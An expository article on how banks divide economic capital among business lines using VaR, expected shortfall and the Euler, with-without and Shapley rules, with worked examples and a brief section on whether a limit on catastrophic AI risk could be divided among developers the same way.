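# Euler and marginal-contribution capital allocation in banks, and whether it could divide catastrophic AI risk

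## Why a bank's risks do not add up, and what it means to divide them

Capital allocation divides a bank's total risk among the parts of the bank that create it. A bank takes risks through its business lines, such as lending or trading, and keeps money in reserve in case they lose heavily. The total it needs is usually smaller than the sum of what the lines would need as separate firms, because the lines rarely all have their worst year together. The bank then has to divide that smaller total among the lines. A common method, the Euler rule, assigns each line a share based on how fast the total rises as that line grows slightly. If a society ever set a limit on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence, it would face a similar problem in dividing that limit among AI developers or models.

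### What economic capital is for

Economic capital is the amount of money a bank decides it needs to absorb rare large losses over a stated period, usually a year, with a stated probability. A lender expects some of its loans to fail, and it covers the average loss through the interest it charges and the provisions on its books. Economic capital covers losses beyond that average, as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, explains in *Range of practices and issues in economic capital frameworks* (2009). Economic capital is a measure of risk, and a bank may actually hold a quite different amount of capital.

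Deutsche Bank's *Pillar 3 Report as of December 31, 2025*, a disclosure that regulators require, shows how large such a figure can be and that its parts do not add up to the total. The bank calculates economic capital separately for four types of risk and then for all four together.

| Component | € million |
|---|---|
| Credit risk (borrowers fail to pay) | 13,395 |
| Market risk (prices move) | 9,970 |
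| Operational risk (errors, fraud, lawsuits) | 4,960 |
| Strategic risk (mainly weak earnings) | 1,980 |
| Sum of the four | 30,305 |
| Diversification benefit | −4,234 |
| Total economic capital | 26,071 |

The diversification benefit is the amount by which the total falls short of the sum, here by about 14%. Deutsche Bank estimates it with a model of how the four risks move together. The benefit grew by €0.7 billion during 2025, partly because the bank changed its market risk models.

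### Two ways to measure a rare loss

To calculate economic capital, a bank needs a risk measure: a formula that turns all the possible losses and their probabilities into one number. Write $L$ for the loss over the year and $\alpha$ for a probability close to one, such as 0.99. Value-at-Risk, or VaR, is the loss that the bank will not exceed with probability $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)=\min\{\ell : P(L\le \ell)\ge \alpha\}.$$

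A 99% VaR of €10 million means that the loss stays at or below €10 million in 99 years out of 100. Expected shortfall, or ES, is the average loss in the worst stated fraction of cases. Tasche (2007), in *Capital Allocation to Business Units and Sub-Portfolios*, writes it as an average of all the VaRs from level $\alpha$ upwards:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(L)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\int_\alpha^1 \mathrm{VaR}_u(L)\,du.$$

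With $\alpha$ at 0.975, this is the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases.

VaR is the smallest loss among a portfolio's worst cases, as Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori (2001) explained in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*. It is easily misread as the worst case itself, and even the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Market risk terminology*, part of the current international rulebook, defines it as a measure of the "worst expected loss" at a given confidence level. The 2001 paper compares two portfolios of €1,000 each. In its worst 5% of cases, the first loses exactly €100, while the second loses anything from €100 up to an arbitrarily large sum. Both have a VaR of €100, but the second has a larger expected shortfall. VaR is even more misleading for a portfolio that sells insurance against an event with a probability below 5%. That portfolio earns a little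 nearly always, so its 5% VaR is negative, as though it carried no risk. VaR could miss the risk of a rare catastrophe in the same way.

### Lines A and B

Suppose a bank has two business lines, A and B. The standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of their yearly results is €3 million for A and €4 million for B. We will use standard deviation as the risk measure for now. These figures are then the lines' stand-alone risks, meaning the risk of each line considered by itself, and they sum to €7 million.

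The risk of the whole bank depends on the correlation between the lines, a number $\rho$ between −1 and 1 that describes how far their results move together in a straight-line way. It equals the covariance of the two losses (the average product of their deviations from their averages) divided by the product of the two standard deviations. The total is

$$\sigma_{A+B}=\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}.$$

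If the lines are independent, $\rho$ is 0 and the total is $\sqrt{9+16}=5$. This is 2 less than the sum of the stand-alone risks, because a bad year for A often coincides with an average or good year for B. With a correlation of 0.5, the total rises to $\sqrt{37}$, about 6.08, and the diversification benefit shrinks from 2 to 0.92. The total reaches the full 7 only at a correlation of 1. Tasche divides the total by the sum of the stand-alone risks and calls the ratio a diversification index. It is 0.71 for the independent lines and 0.87 at a correlation of 0.5. For Deutsche Bank's four risk types, it is 0.86.

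The result is much the same if the bank measures risk by VaR or expected shortfall, provided that losses follow a normal distribution and average zero. The 99% VaR is then 2.33 times the standard deviation, and the 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 times it. The VaRs of A and B are about 7.0 and 9.3, compared with 11.6 for the bank.

When losses are not jointly normal, a correlation is not enough, and the bank needs the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of losses across its lines. For two lines this is the function $F(a,b)=P(L_A\le a,\;L_B\le b)$. Two pairs of lines can have the same correlation but behave very differently in the worst year of a hundred, if losses in one pair are always loosely related and losses in the other are unrelated until a crisis hits both lines. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision warned that methods built on correlations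 alone tend to underestimate this dependence among extreme losses. A copula, a function that joins the separate loss distributions into a joint one, is more flexible. Deutsche Bank uses one to link its four risk types. However, a bank can hardly check the copula's parameters against experience, because the joint disasters they describe are so rare.

### Who gets the missing 2?

The bank now wants to divide its 5 between the two lines, in shares $K_A$ and $K_B$. The obvious requirement is full allocation, meaning $K_A+K_B=5$. Charging each line its stand-alone risk fails this requirement because the charges add up to 7.

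The head of line A could argue that a bank with only line B would need 4, so A adds just 1 to the total of 5. By the same reasoning, B adds 2, because a bank with only line A would need 3. Both calculations are correct, but charging the lines 1 and 2 covers only 3 of the 5 and leaves 2 unallocated.

Another condition is that no business line's share should exceed its stand-alone risk. *Sharpening Shapley Allocation* (Scaringi and Bianchetti, 2025) uses game theory to describe allocation, treating business lines as players who can form coalitions. A player whose share exceeds its stand-alone risk would be better off alone. So $K_A$ should be at most 3 and $K_B$ at most 4, and because the shares total 5, $K_A$ should be between 1 and 3. The width of that range, 2, equals the whole diversification benefit, so the conditions so far don't determine how to divide any of it.

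Two simple rules divide the benefit without regard to which line causes it. Splitting it equally leaves A with 2 and B with 3, while splitting it in proportion to stand-alone risk leaves them with about 2.14 and 2.86. If the bank added a third line whose losses always offset those of the rest, and a fourth that duplicated line B, the proportional rule would give both the same percentage discount, even though the third lowers the bank's risk and the fourth raises it.

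Banks care about these shares mostly because they feed into prices. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision describes how banks compute a minimum interest rate for a loan, or a minimum return for a deal, from the economic capital they allocate to it. Banks also compare business lines by dividing each line's profit by its capital. Suppose line A earns €0.3 million a year and the bank demands a return of 15%. If the allocation rule gives A €3 million of capital, its return is 10% and the bank should shrink it. If a different rule gives the same line €1 million, its return is 30% and the bank should expand it.

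Shares also work as limits, since a business line must keep its risk within the capital it has received. They also help the bank find concentrations, which are exposures large enough or similar enough to threaten it together. If a bank lends mostly to property developers, one more loan to a developer may add more to its total risk than a loan to a business in another trade, even if the second loan is riskier by itself.

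Tasche cites Gründl and Schmeiser (2007), who concluded that insurance companies do not need capital allocation at all.

### When the whole exceeds its parts

So far the total has always come out below the sum. That is a property of the risk measure, and some measures lack it. A risk measure $\varrho$ is subadditive if, for any two losses,

$$\varrho(L_A+L_B)\le \varrho(L_A)+\varrho(L_B).$$

Subadditivity is one of four properties that Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed as the test of a sensible risk measure. They called a measure that has all four coherent. The other three are:

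- Monotonicity: if one portfolio does at least as well as another in every scenario, its risk is no higher.
- Homogeneity of degree one: doubling every exposure doubles the risk.
- Translation invariance: adding a fixed sum of safe money lowers the risk by that sum.

The standard deviation fails monotonicity because a portfolio with large, varying gains and no losses still has a positive standard deviation. This is one reason to treat the 3-4-5 example only as an illustration.

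Expected shortfall is coherent. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) gives a proof of its subadditivity that needs almost no mathematics. With 1,000 equally likely scenarios, each with a loss for line A and a loss for line B, the bank's expected shortfall at 97.5% is its average loss in its 25 worst scenarios. In those 25 scenarios, line A loses on average no more than it does in its own 25 worst, which may be different ones, and the same holds for line B. The bank's expected shortfall is therefore no more than the sum of the two lines' expected shortfalls. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) shows that coherence holds for every loss distribution with a finite average loss. The exact definition matters, because close variants can lose coherence when losses come in jumps.

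VaR is not subadditive in general, so the VaR of a portfolio can exceed the sum of the VaRs of its parts. Acerbi and colleagues used the example of two bonds, each of which repays 100 with probability 95%, 90 with probability 2% and 70 with probability 3%. The issuers are rivals, and at most one of them can default. Each bond repays 98.9 on average. In the worst 5% of cases a single bond repays 90 or less, so its VaR is 8.9. The pair repays 197.8 on average but has a 6% chance of repaying only 170, which covers the whole worst 5% of cases. Its VaR is therefore 27.8, compared with 17.8 for the two bonds measured separately. Expected shortfall is 20.9 for each bond and 27.8 for the pair, which is less than the separate total of 41.8.

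Because VaR is not always subadditive, Acerbi and Tasche thought it should not be called a risk measure at all. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision was less concerned. VaR is subadditive for the normal and related distributions, and many practitioners told the Committee that they rarely met the problem. It is more of a concern when losses are very lopsided, as with loans that are nearly always repaid. Banks have often compromised by using VaR to calculate the total and expected shortfall to divide it, as Deutsche Bank still does for credit risk. The practitioners' experience is less reassuring for catastrophes, because a loss that is zero in almost every year and enormous in one is about as lopsided as a loss can be.

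Adding separately calculated risks can also understate the total, whichever risk measure a bank uses. A bank that lends in foreign currency may calculate the risk that exchange rates move, and separately the risk that borrowers default, and add the two. But a fall in the borrower's own currency makes the loan harder to repay, so an exchange-rate move can cause a default. The true risk can then exceed the sum, even with expected shortfall. Subadditivity limits the total risk only when the total loss is the sum of the losses measured separately, and here the combination produces a further loss that neither calculation included.

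### The same question for AI

Suppose a government or group of governments set a catastrophic risk total, meaning a limit on the probability or expected harm of AI catastrophe from all sources together over a stated period. As an invented example, the limit might be a one in a thousand chance per decade of an AI-related event that kills a million people. Could a regulator divide this total among correlated sources, as a bank divides its economic capital among business lines?

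Dividing catastrophic AI risk would first require a total, and AI companies do not currently work with one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, levels of performance that trigger extra safeguards, rather than on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the companies' published safety policies and found none that expressed its risk tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. xAI did quantify severity for misuse, as more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain attacks.

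Whether risks add up also depends on the unit used to measure them. If harms add, the total expected harm equals the sum of the individual expected harms, whatever the correlation. The banking problem appears only when the total is a probability or a measure of the worst cases, such as expected shortfall.

A source would be anything that receives a share of the total, such as an AI developer, a single model, or a type of harm like help with biological weapons. Some proposals divide more finely. *CENTRY* (2026), for example, splits one AI system's risk budget among its data, hardware and models. Sources could be correlated if two developers trained their models on similar data and ended up with the same flaw, or if one method of evading safeguards worked on both developers' models. Sources could also interact, like the currency and the borrower, if one developer's model helped someone steal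 or misuse another's.

A share would be the part of the total that the regulator assigns to one source, and all the shares would add up to the total. It might cap what a developer may deploy, or be the basis for a fee. It differs from what AI companies call marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline, often the models already available.

To divide 5 between lines A and B, a bank needs to know how much each line can lose and how the losses move together. The Euler rule also requires that it make sense to enlarge a line by, say, one per cent. A bank can enlarge a loan book simply by lending one per cent more. It is much less clear what it would mean to enlarge an AI developer, or a type of harm, by one per cent.

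## Mathematical proofs for the Euler rule

The Euler rule bases each business line's share of a bank's total risk on how much that total would rise if the line grew by one per cent. The shares add up exactly to the total. Between 1999 and 2005 Dirk Tasche, Michel Denault and Michael Kalkbrener each proposed a different requirement for a good allocation, and each arrived at the Euler shares.

### From weights to shares

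Give each line a weight $u$, where 1 means its present size, 1.01 means one per cent larger and 0 means that the line is absent. The total risk is then a function of the weights. For two lines and a risk measure $\varrho$ it is

$$f(u_A,u_B)=\varrho(u_A L_A+u_B L_B),$$

and the bank's actual total is $f(1,1)$.

Now suppose that the risk measure is homogeneous of degree one. In terms of the weights, this means that for any $h>0$

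$$f(hu_A,hu_B)=h\,f(u_A,u_B).$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to $h$ and then set $h=1$. The right side becomes $f(u_A,u_B)$. By the chain rule, the left side becomes a sum with one term per line:

$$f(u_A,u_B)=u_A\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_A}+u_B\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_B}.$$

This is Euler's eighteenth-century theorem on homogeneous functions. When both weights are 1, the two terms on the right are the Euler shares $K_A$ and $K_B$. Each share is the line's size times the rate at which total risk rises as the line grows slightly, and the two shares add up to the total risk.

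Tasche notes that the converse also holds: the terms add up to the total at all weights only if the risk measure is homogeneous of degree one. Variance, the square of the standard deviation, is not, because doubling every exposure quadruples it. If lines A and B are independent, the bank's variance is 25, but the two terms are 18 and 32, for a total of 50. *A note on representation of BSDE-based dynamic risk measures and dynamic capital allocations* (2018) points out that the Aumann-Shapley share still adds up in such cases. This share averages a line's marginal contribution while all lines grow together from zero to full size, and here it gives 9 and 16. If the risk measure is homogeneous of degree one, the marginal contribution stays constant during that growth, so the two rules agree.

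### The shares of lines A and B

With standard deviation as the risk measure, the total for lines A and B is

$$f(u_A,u_B)=\sqrt{9u_A^2+16u_B^2+24\rho\,u_Au_B}.$$

Its slopes at full size in $u_A$ and $u_B$ are $(9+12\rho)$ and $(16+12\rho)$, each divided by the total. If the lines are independent, A's share is $9/5=1.8$ and B's is $16/5=3.2$. At a correlation of 0.5, the shares are $15/6.08$, about 2.47, and $22/6.08$, about 3.62. If A grows by one per cent when the lines are independent, the total rises from 5 to 5.018, and a hundred times that increase is about 1.8, which matches A's share.

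The numerator $9+12\rho$ is the covariance of A's loss with the loss of the whole bank, which includes A itself. For any number of lines,

$$K_i=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_i,L)}{\sigma_L}.$$

A line therefore receives a large share of capital if it tends to lose money when the bank does, and it can receive a negative share if it tends to gain at those times. If the correlation between A and B were −0.9, the total would be 1.84, B's share would be 2.82 and A's would be −0.98. A would receive a capital credit because making it slightly larger would make the bank safer.

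### The shares under VaR and expected shortfall

For the two risk measures that banks use most, Tasche gives these formulas, here written for losses:

$$K_i^{\mathrm{VaR}}=E\big[L_i \mid L=\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)\big],\qquad K_i^{\mathrm{ES}}=E\big[L_i \mid L\ge \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(L)\big].$$

Under VaR, a line's share is its expected loss when the bank's total loss equals VaR. Under expected shortfall, it is the line's expected loss when the total loss equals or exceeds VaR.

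In the list of 1,000 equally likely scenarios, the bank's 97.5% expected shortfall is its average loss in the 25 worst. If line A grows very slightly, the same 25 scenarios remain the worst (unless there was a tie), and the bank's average loss in them rises in proportion to A's average loss in them. A's Euler share of expected shortfall is therefore its average loss in those 25 scenarios. The bank's VaR is its loss in the 26th-worst scenario, so A's VaR share is A's loss in that scenario. Because a single scenario provides so little information, banks usually average A's losses over scenarios with nearly the same total loss.

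The VaR share can be perverse for this reason. *Some Properties of Euler Capital Allocation* (Holden, 2024) gives an example with two independent assets. The first loses 200 with probability 0.75%, the second loses 100 with the same probability, and each otherwise loses nothing. Each has a 99% VaR of zero, but together they have a VaR of 100. The total loss is exactly 100 only when the second asset fails alone, so the second asset receives the entire 100 and the first receives nothing. Expected shortfall works much better here. Each asset's share is its average loss in the worst 1% of cases, which is 150 for the first and about 26 for the second.

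For normal losses with an average of zero, the choice of measure makes no difference to the percentages. The expected loss of a line, given the total loss, is then a fixed fraction of that total:

$$E[L_i\mid L=\ell]=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(L_i,L)}{\mathrm{var}(L)}\,\ell .$$

If A and B are independent, the fractions are 9/25 and 16/25, or 36% and 64%. The same fractions apply to the standard deviation of 5, the 99% VaR of 11.6 and the 97.5% expected shortfall of 11.7. At a correlation of 0.5, A's fraction rises to 15/37, about 41%.

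Covariances are easy to compute, so a bank may use these fractions even when losses are not normal. The shares still add up, but they are no longer Euler shares. *Sensible and efficient capital allocation for credit portfolios*, by Kalkbrener, Lotter and Overbeck, tested allocation methods on a sample portfolio and found problems with those built on VaR. According to Holden, the paper reported that an asset could receive more capital than the bank could possibly lose on it. Holden attributes this to the covariance shortcut. An asset's true Euler share is an average of losses on that asset, so it cannot exceed the largest possible loss.

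### Return on capital

Banks compare their business lines by return on risk-adjusted capital (RORAC), the ratio of expected profit to capital. Tasche calls an allocation RORAC compatible if, whenever a line's RORAC is higher than the bank's, slightly enlarging that line raises the RORAC of the whole bank. In a 1999 working paper, *Risk Contributions and Performance Measurement*, Tasche proved that for a smooth risk measure, only the Euler allocation is RORAC compatible whatever the lines' expected profits.

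To see why, write $m_i$ for the line's expected profit and $m$ for the bank's. If the line grows by a small fraction $h$, profit rises by $h\,m_i$ and risk rises by about $h$ times the slope $\partial f/\partial u_i$. The bank's ratio of profit to risk improves if the extra profit per unit of extra risk beats the existing ratio, that is, if

$$\frac{m_i}{\partial f/\partial u_i}>\frac{m}{f}.$$

The left side is the line's RORAC if its capital is the Euler share. With any other share, the comparison is wrong for some profits.

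Suppose the independent lines A and B expect profits of €0.4 million and €0.6 million, and the bank holds €5 million of capital, so its RORAC is 20%. Dividing the capital in proportion to stand-alone risk gives A €2.14 million and B €2.86 million. A then appears to earn 18.7% and B 21%, so the bank would expand B. With the Euler shares, A earns 22.2% and B 18.75%, so the bank would expand A. Enlarging B by a tenth lowers the bank's return to 19.9%, while enlarging A by a tenth raises it to 20.06%.

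The guarantee covers only small changes. If the bank doubled A, the bank's return would fall to 19.4%, because A's share grows faster than A's profit. The bank's return is highest when A is about 19% larger relative to B than it is now, and both lines and the bank then earn 20.07%. A bank therefore has to recalculate the shares as it changes its mix.

Tasche also notes a practical objection, which he attributes to Schwaiger (2006), that the rule does not suit large institutions that leave risk management to separate units. If B doubled in size, A's share would fall from 1.8 to 1.05 and its RORAC would rise from 22% to 38%, though A had changed nothing. The new RORAC is correct for deciding whether A should grow, but it is a poor basis for its manager's bonus.

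*Suitability of Capital Allocations for Performance Measurement* (2013) extends the result to ratios in which the reward, like the risk, need not be a simple sum over the lines. If the bank uses the reward's slopes to divide the reward among the lines, it must use the risk's slopes to divide the risk.

The same reasoning counts against banks that measure the total with VaR and divide it with expected shortfall. Holden tested this combination on two assets with occasional, widely spread losses. When he used VaR for both steps, the bank's RORAC peaked with 30% of the portfolio in the first asset, and when he used expected shortfall for both, it peaked at 70%. In both cases the two assets earned equal returns at the peak. When he mixed the measures, the assets' returns were far apart at the best portfolio, and cutting back the asset with the lower return could make the bank worse off. Holden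 concludes that a bank obliged to use VaR for the total should also use it for the shares. But that would bring back the perverse VaR shares of his other example, so using expected shortfall for both is the cleaner solution.

### Coalitions of business lines

Denault (2001), in *Coherent allocation of risk capital*, treated the division as a cooperative game and applied the stand-alone condition to groups of lines as well as single lines. No line or group should be allocated more capital inside the bank than it would need as a separate firm. The allocations that meet this condition form what game theorists call the core. For independent A and B, the core is the range already found, with A's share between 1 and 3.

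The core shrinks once players can join a group with only part of their business. In this "fuzzy" version of the game, all of A might combine with 90% of B. The condition for every set of weights between 0 and 1 is

$$u_AK_A+u_BK_B\le f(u_A,u_B).$$

An equal split of the diversification benefit charges A 2 and B 3. All of A and 90% of B would together pay $2+2.7=4.70$, but as a separate firm they would need only $\sqrt{9+12.96}=4.69$, so they would do better to leave. Under the Euler shares they would pay 4.68 and have no reason to leave.

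*Risk capital allocation and cooperative pricing of insurance liabilities* (Tsanakas and Barnett, 2003) sets out the general result, which comes from the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. If the risk measure is subadditive and homogeneous, and its slopes exist at full size, the fuzzy core contains only the Euler shares. For any allocation in the fuzzy core, the gap between the capital a group would need outside the bank and the capital it is allocated inside, $f(u_A,u_B)-u_AK_A-u_BK_B$, is never negative, and it is zero for the whole bank. The gap is therefore at a minimum there, so its slopes are zero and each share equals the corresponding slope of total capital.

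Denault also wanted symmetry, which means that two lines should receive the same share if they add the same amount of risk to every group that contains neither. Buch and Dorfleitner's *Coherent risk measures, coherent capital allocations, and the gradient allocation principle* showed that the Euler rule has this property in general only if the risk measure is linear, and a linear measure gives no credit for diversification.

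An invented example shows how symmetry fails. Line A loses 10 in a flood. Line B loses 10 in a strike and gains 1 in a flood. Each event has a probability of 1%, and they never coincide. At the 99% level each line has an expected shortfall of 10 by itself, so symmetry would require equal shares. But the bank loses 9 in a flood and 10 in a strike, so the strike is its worst 1% of cases and the Euler rule allocates all 10 to B. This allocation is right for judging a small change in size, because shrinking A a little would not lower the total, but it is harder to defend as a fair division of responsibility.

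### Kalkbrener's axioms

Kalkbrener (2005), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Capital Allocation*, started from neither profits nor bargaining. Kalkbrener asked for a rule that assigns a share to any portfolio, real or hypothetical, as part of a given bank, and required three things of it:

- Linearity: the share of two portfolios together is the sum of their separate shares.
- Diversification: no portfolio's share exceeds its stand-alone risk.
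- Continuity: a small change to the bank changes the shares only slightly.

Under linearity, A's share stays the same if the bank reorganises B into ten departments. A rule of this kind exists only for risk measures that are subadditive and homogeneous of degree one, and for each such measure only one rule satisfies the axioms.

The first two axioms almost pin down the answer by themselves. Consider a hypothetical portfolio that consists of the whole bank plus an extra fraction $h$ of line A. Its share is $\varrho(L)+hK_A$ by linearity, and by the diversification axiom this is at most its stand-alone risk:

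$$\varrho(L)+hK_A\le\varrho(L+hL_A).$$

For the independent lines, setting $h$ to 0.01 gives $K_A\le1.806$, and setting it to −0.01, which shrinks A, gives $K_A\ge1.794$. Both bounds approach 1.8 as $h$ approaches zero.

The bounds are equal only if the total has the same slope in both directions. Suppose B no longer gains anything in the flood. The bank then loses 10 in either disaster. Enlarging A raises the bank's worst loss, but shrinking A doesn't lower it, because the strike still costs 10. Any division of the 10 between A and B, from none for A to all of it, then satisfies linearity and diversification.

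Grechuk, Palczewski and Palczewski (2018), in *On the solution uniqueness in portfolio optimization and risk analysis*, found that such ties are to be expected, at least when a bank works from a finite list of scenarios, because the search for the best portfolio tends to end at exactly the points where slopes disagree. They propose averaging the slopes over a small ball of nearby weights and shrinking the ball to a point, which here gives 5 to each line. They also show that this average is the only choice that meets four conditions they set, including continuity and invariance to rotation of the axes.

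Kalkbrener's theorem excludes VaR because VaR is not subadditive. *Expected Shortfall and Beyond* (Tasche, 2002) gives an example with two independent business lines whose losses have the same very heavy-tailed distribution. Each line has a 99% VaR of 98, but together they have a VaR of about 203. The Euler rule allocates about 101.6 to each line, which is more than either would need alone. The paper also proves that, for smooth and homogeneous risk measures, the Euler rule never allocates a line more than its stand-alone risk if and only if the measure is subadditive.

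Denault's and Kalkbrener's arguments are more alike than they look, since both rest on an inequality between a share and a stand-alone risk, and both require subadditivity. Tasche's RORAC argument does not require subadditivity, so a bank that divides VaR by the Euler rule can still claim that its shares give the right signals for growth, but not that every line benefits from belonging to the bank. In *An axiomatic characterization of capital allocations of coherent risk measures*, Kalkbrener (2009) showed that every coherent risk measure has at least one coherent allocation, and that every coherent allocation comes from a coherent measure.

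### The diversification index

Tasche calls a line's Euler share divided by its stand-alone risk the marginal diversification index. It is the line's counterpart to the bank's diversification index, which was 5/7 for the independent lines.

| | Stand-alone risk | Euler share (correlation 0) | Index | Euler share (correlation 0.5) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line A | 3 | 1.80 | 0.60 | 2.47 | 0.82 |
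| Line B | 4 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 3.62 | 0.90 |
| Bank | 7 | 5.00 | 0.71 | 6.08 | 0.87 |

When standard deviation is the risk measure, a line's index is the correlation between its loss and the bank's. If the line's index is below the bank's, slightly expanding the line lowers the bank's index. This is the RORAC result with stand-alone risk in place of profit. Enlarging A by a tenth lowers the bank's index from 0.714 to 0.710, while enlarging B by a tenth raises it to 0.720.

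Tasche warns that there is no obvious level at which a bank counts as well diversified, and suggests looking at how much its diversification could still improve. For A and B, there is very little room for improvement. Even if the bank enlarged A until both lines had equal stand-alone risks, the index would fall only to 0.707.

At the other extreme, the index is 1 when all losses rise and fall with one common factor. *Measuring sectoral diversification in an asymptotic multi-factor framework* (Tasche, 2006) shows that the Euler shares under VaR or expected shortfall then equal the stand-alone risks, so there is no diversification benefit to divide. The Basel II capital formula for loans comes from such a model, which is why a loan's capital under the formula does not depend on the rest of the bank. Adding a second factor may make little difference. In one of the paper's examples, a tenth of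 a loan portfolio depended on an independent factor instead of the common one, and the 99.9% VaR fell only from 37.4% of the portfolio to 34.7%.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs rest on five assumptions, which are mostly reasonable for a bank's trading positions and loans and less so elsewhere.

- Losses add. The total loss is the sum of the lines' losses, each multiplied by its weight, with no extra loss from the combination. Boonen, Tsanakas and Wuethrich studied insurance portfolios in which risk does not scale in this simple way. The allocation they propose still gives the right signals for improving profit, but it generally falls outside the core, so some group of policies may pay more than it would alone.

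- The joint distribution is known and fixed. Holden states openly that the paper takes the distributions and correlations as given. They must also stay the same while a line grows, which fails if a bank can lend more only by accepting worse borrowers. Nor does the rule allow for later changes in the rest of the portfolio. In one of Holden's examples, the same investment has a RORAC of 7.1% beside one kind of asset and 4.4% beside another. A bank that commits itself for two years while its other assets turn over should therefore average over the portfolios it expects to hold.

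- Exposures can be scaled smoothly. It must make sense to enlarge a line by any small fraction, and doubling everything must double the risk. Tasche's 2006 paper considers this natural as long as the position is small compared with the market and the bank could sell it without difficulty. A holding so large that its sale would push down the price breaks the assumption, because twice the holding is then more than twice as risky.

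- The risk measure is smooth at the bank's present size. For VaR and expected shortfall, this roughly means that the total loss can take a continuous range of values without jumps. Buch and Dorfleitner note that smoothness everywhere would be too much to ask. A subadditive and homogeneous measure that had well-defined slopes even for an empty portfolio would have to be linear.

- Returns are in the same unit as risk. Only the RORAC argument depends on this. A bank divides euros of profit by euros of capital and can compare the result with what its shareholders demand. If an AI regulator measured risk in expected deaths and benefits in money, it could still rank developers by benefit per unit of risk, provided that it measured all the benefits in the same way. But the ratio would not show whether any of the risk was worth taking unless the regulator also put a price on a life.

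## Mathematical results on rival rules, and where each rule fails

The Euler rule measures how a bank's required capital changes when a business line grows or shrinks slightly. A bank considering selling a line needs to know how its required capital would change if the whole line disappeared, and several rival rules start from that question. They divide capital between lines A and B differently, and each, like the Euler rule, lacks some property a bank might want.

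### Removing a whole line

A line's with-without contribution is the bank's total risk minus what that total would be with the whole line removed. For the independent lines, the contributions are 1 for A and 2 for B, as found earlier, which leaves 2 of the bank's total risk of 5 unallocated.

With-without contributions can never sum to more than the total if the risk measure is subadditive and homogeneous of degree one. To prove this for a bank with $n$ lines, write $L_{-i}$ for the loss of the bank without line $i$, and imagine $n$ smaller banks that each lack a different line. Every line belongs to $n-1$ of these banks, so their losses add up to $(n-1)L$. Homogeneity and then subadditivity give

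$$(n-1)\,\varrho(L)=\varrho\Big(\sum_i L_{-i}\Big)\le\sum_i\varrho(L_{-i}).$$

The sum of the contributions is therefore

$$\sum_i\big[\varrho(L)-\varrho(L_{-i})\big]=n\,\varrho(L)-\sum_i\varrho(L_{-i})\le n\,\varrho(L)-(n-1)\,\varrho(L)=\varrho(L).$$

With two lines, the shortfall equals the diversification benefit, here 2. With a hundred independent lines that each have a standard deviation of 1, the total is 10, but removing any one line lowers it by only 0.05, so the contributions add up to about half of the total. If the measure is not subadditive, the contributions can add up to more than the total. The two rival bonds each had a VaR of 8.9 alone, and their combined VaR was 27.8, so each contributes 18.9 and the contributions sum to 37.8.

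Tasche gives the stronger result that, for smooth measures, no line's with-without contribution exceeds its Euler share. More generally, Csóka and Pintér (2015) point out in *On the Impossibility of Fair Risk Allocation* that every allocation in the core charges each line at least its with-without contribution. For line A, that contribution is 1, the lower end of the range from 1 to 3.

### Leaving the remainder unallocated

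In *Theory of Risk Capital in Financial Firms* (1993), Merton and Perold argued that a firm generally cannot allocate all of its capital to its businesses, and that trying to do so "can significantly distort the true profitability of individual businesses". They were considering large decisions, such as whether to leave a line of business or buy a new one. For those decisions, the with-without contribution is the right figure, and the remaining 2 belongs to the bank as a whole.

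Suppose A earns €0.2 million a year and capital costs the bank 15% a year. Closing A would free €1 million of capital and save €0.15 million a year, which is less than A earns, so the bank should keep it. With the Euler share of €1.8 million, A would be charged €0.27 million a year and would seem to lose money. A manager who closed A for this reason would cost the bank €50,000 a year. The Euler share is still a correct guide to small changes, because shrinking A slightly would help. The best choice is to shrink A by about a third, which improves the bank's result by about €12,500 a year.

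Myers and Read (2001), in *Capital Allocation for Insurance Companies*, accepted Merton and Perold's argument for whole lines but saw no reason to give up full allocation across the lines a firm already has. In their example, an insurer has three lines, each with expected claims worth $100 today, and needs $150 of capital to keep its default risk at a chosen level. The marginal shares are $38, $50 and $63, which add up to $150 before rounding. As separate companies, the lines would need $43, $56 and $72. Removing them one at a time would lower the requirement by only $35, $46 and $58, or $139 in all. Myers and Read called any allocation based on these last figures "at best arbitrary, and probably perverse".

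A bank can make the with-without contributions add up by scaling them all by the same factor, which gives 1.67 for A and 3.33 for B. Tasche warns that the scaled shares are generally not RORAC compatible, meaning that they can mislead the bank about what to expand. If A expected a profit of €0.35 million and B €0.65 million, A would appear to earn 21% on its scaled share and B 19.5%, so the bank would expand A. But enlarging A by a tenth would lower the bank's return from 20% to 19.96%. A earns 19.4% on its Euler share and B 20.3%, which correctly favours B.

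### Averaging over every order

The size of a line's contribution depends on which lines are already there. If A comes first it adds 3, and if it comes after B it adds 1. The Shapley share, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, averages these contributions over every order in which the lines could be added. For A that is $(3+1)/2=2$, and for B it is $(4+2)/2=3$. The shares always add up to the total, because in any single order the contributions build up from nothing to the whole bank. For $n$ lines the formula is

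$$K_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[\varrho(L_S+L_i)-\varrho(L_S)\big],$$

where $S$ runs over every group of lines that excludes $i$, $|S|$ is the number of lines in the group, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those lines come before $i$.

With two lines, the Shapley rule splits the diversification benefit equally. It therefore has the weakness found earlier, that all of A and 90% of B would do better as a separate firm. It can also mislead the bank about its mix. With the earlier profits of €0.4 million and €0.6 million, A and B both earn 20% on their Shapley shares, so the bank would leave its mix unchanged, although enlarging A would raise its return.

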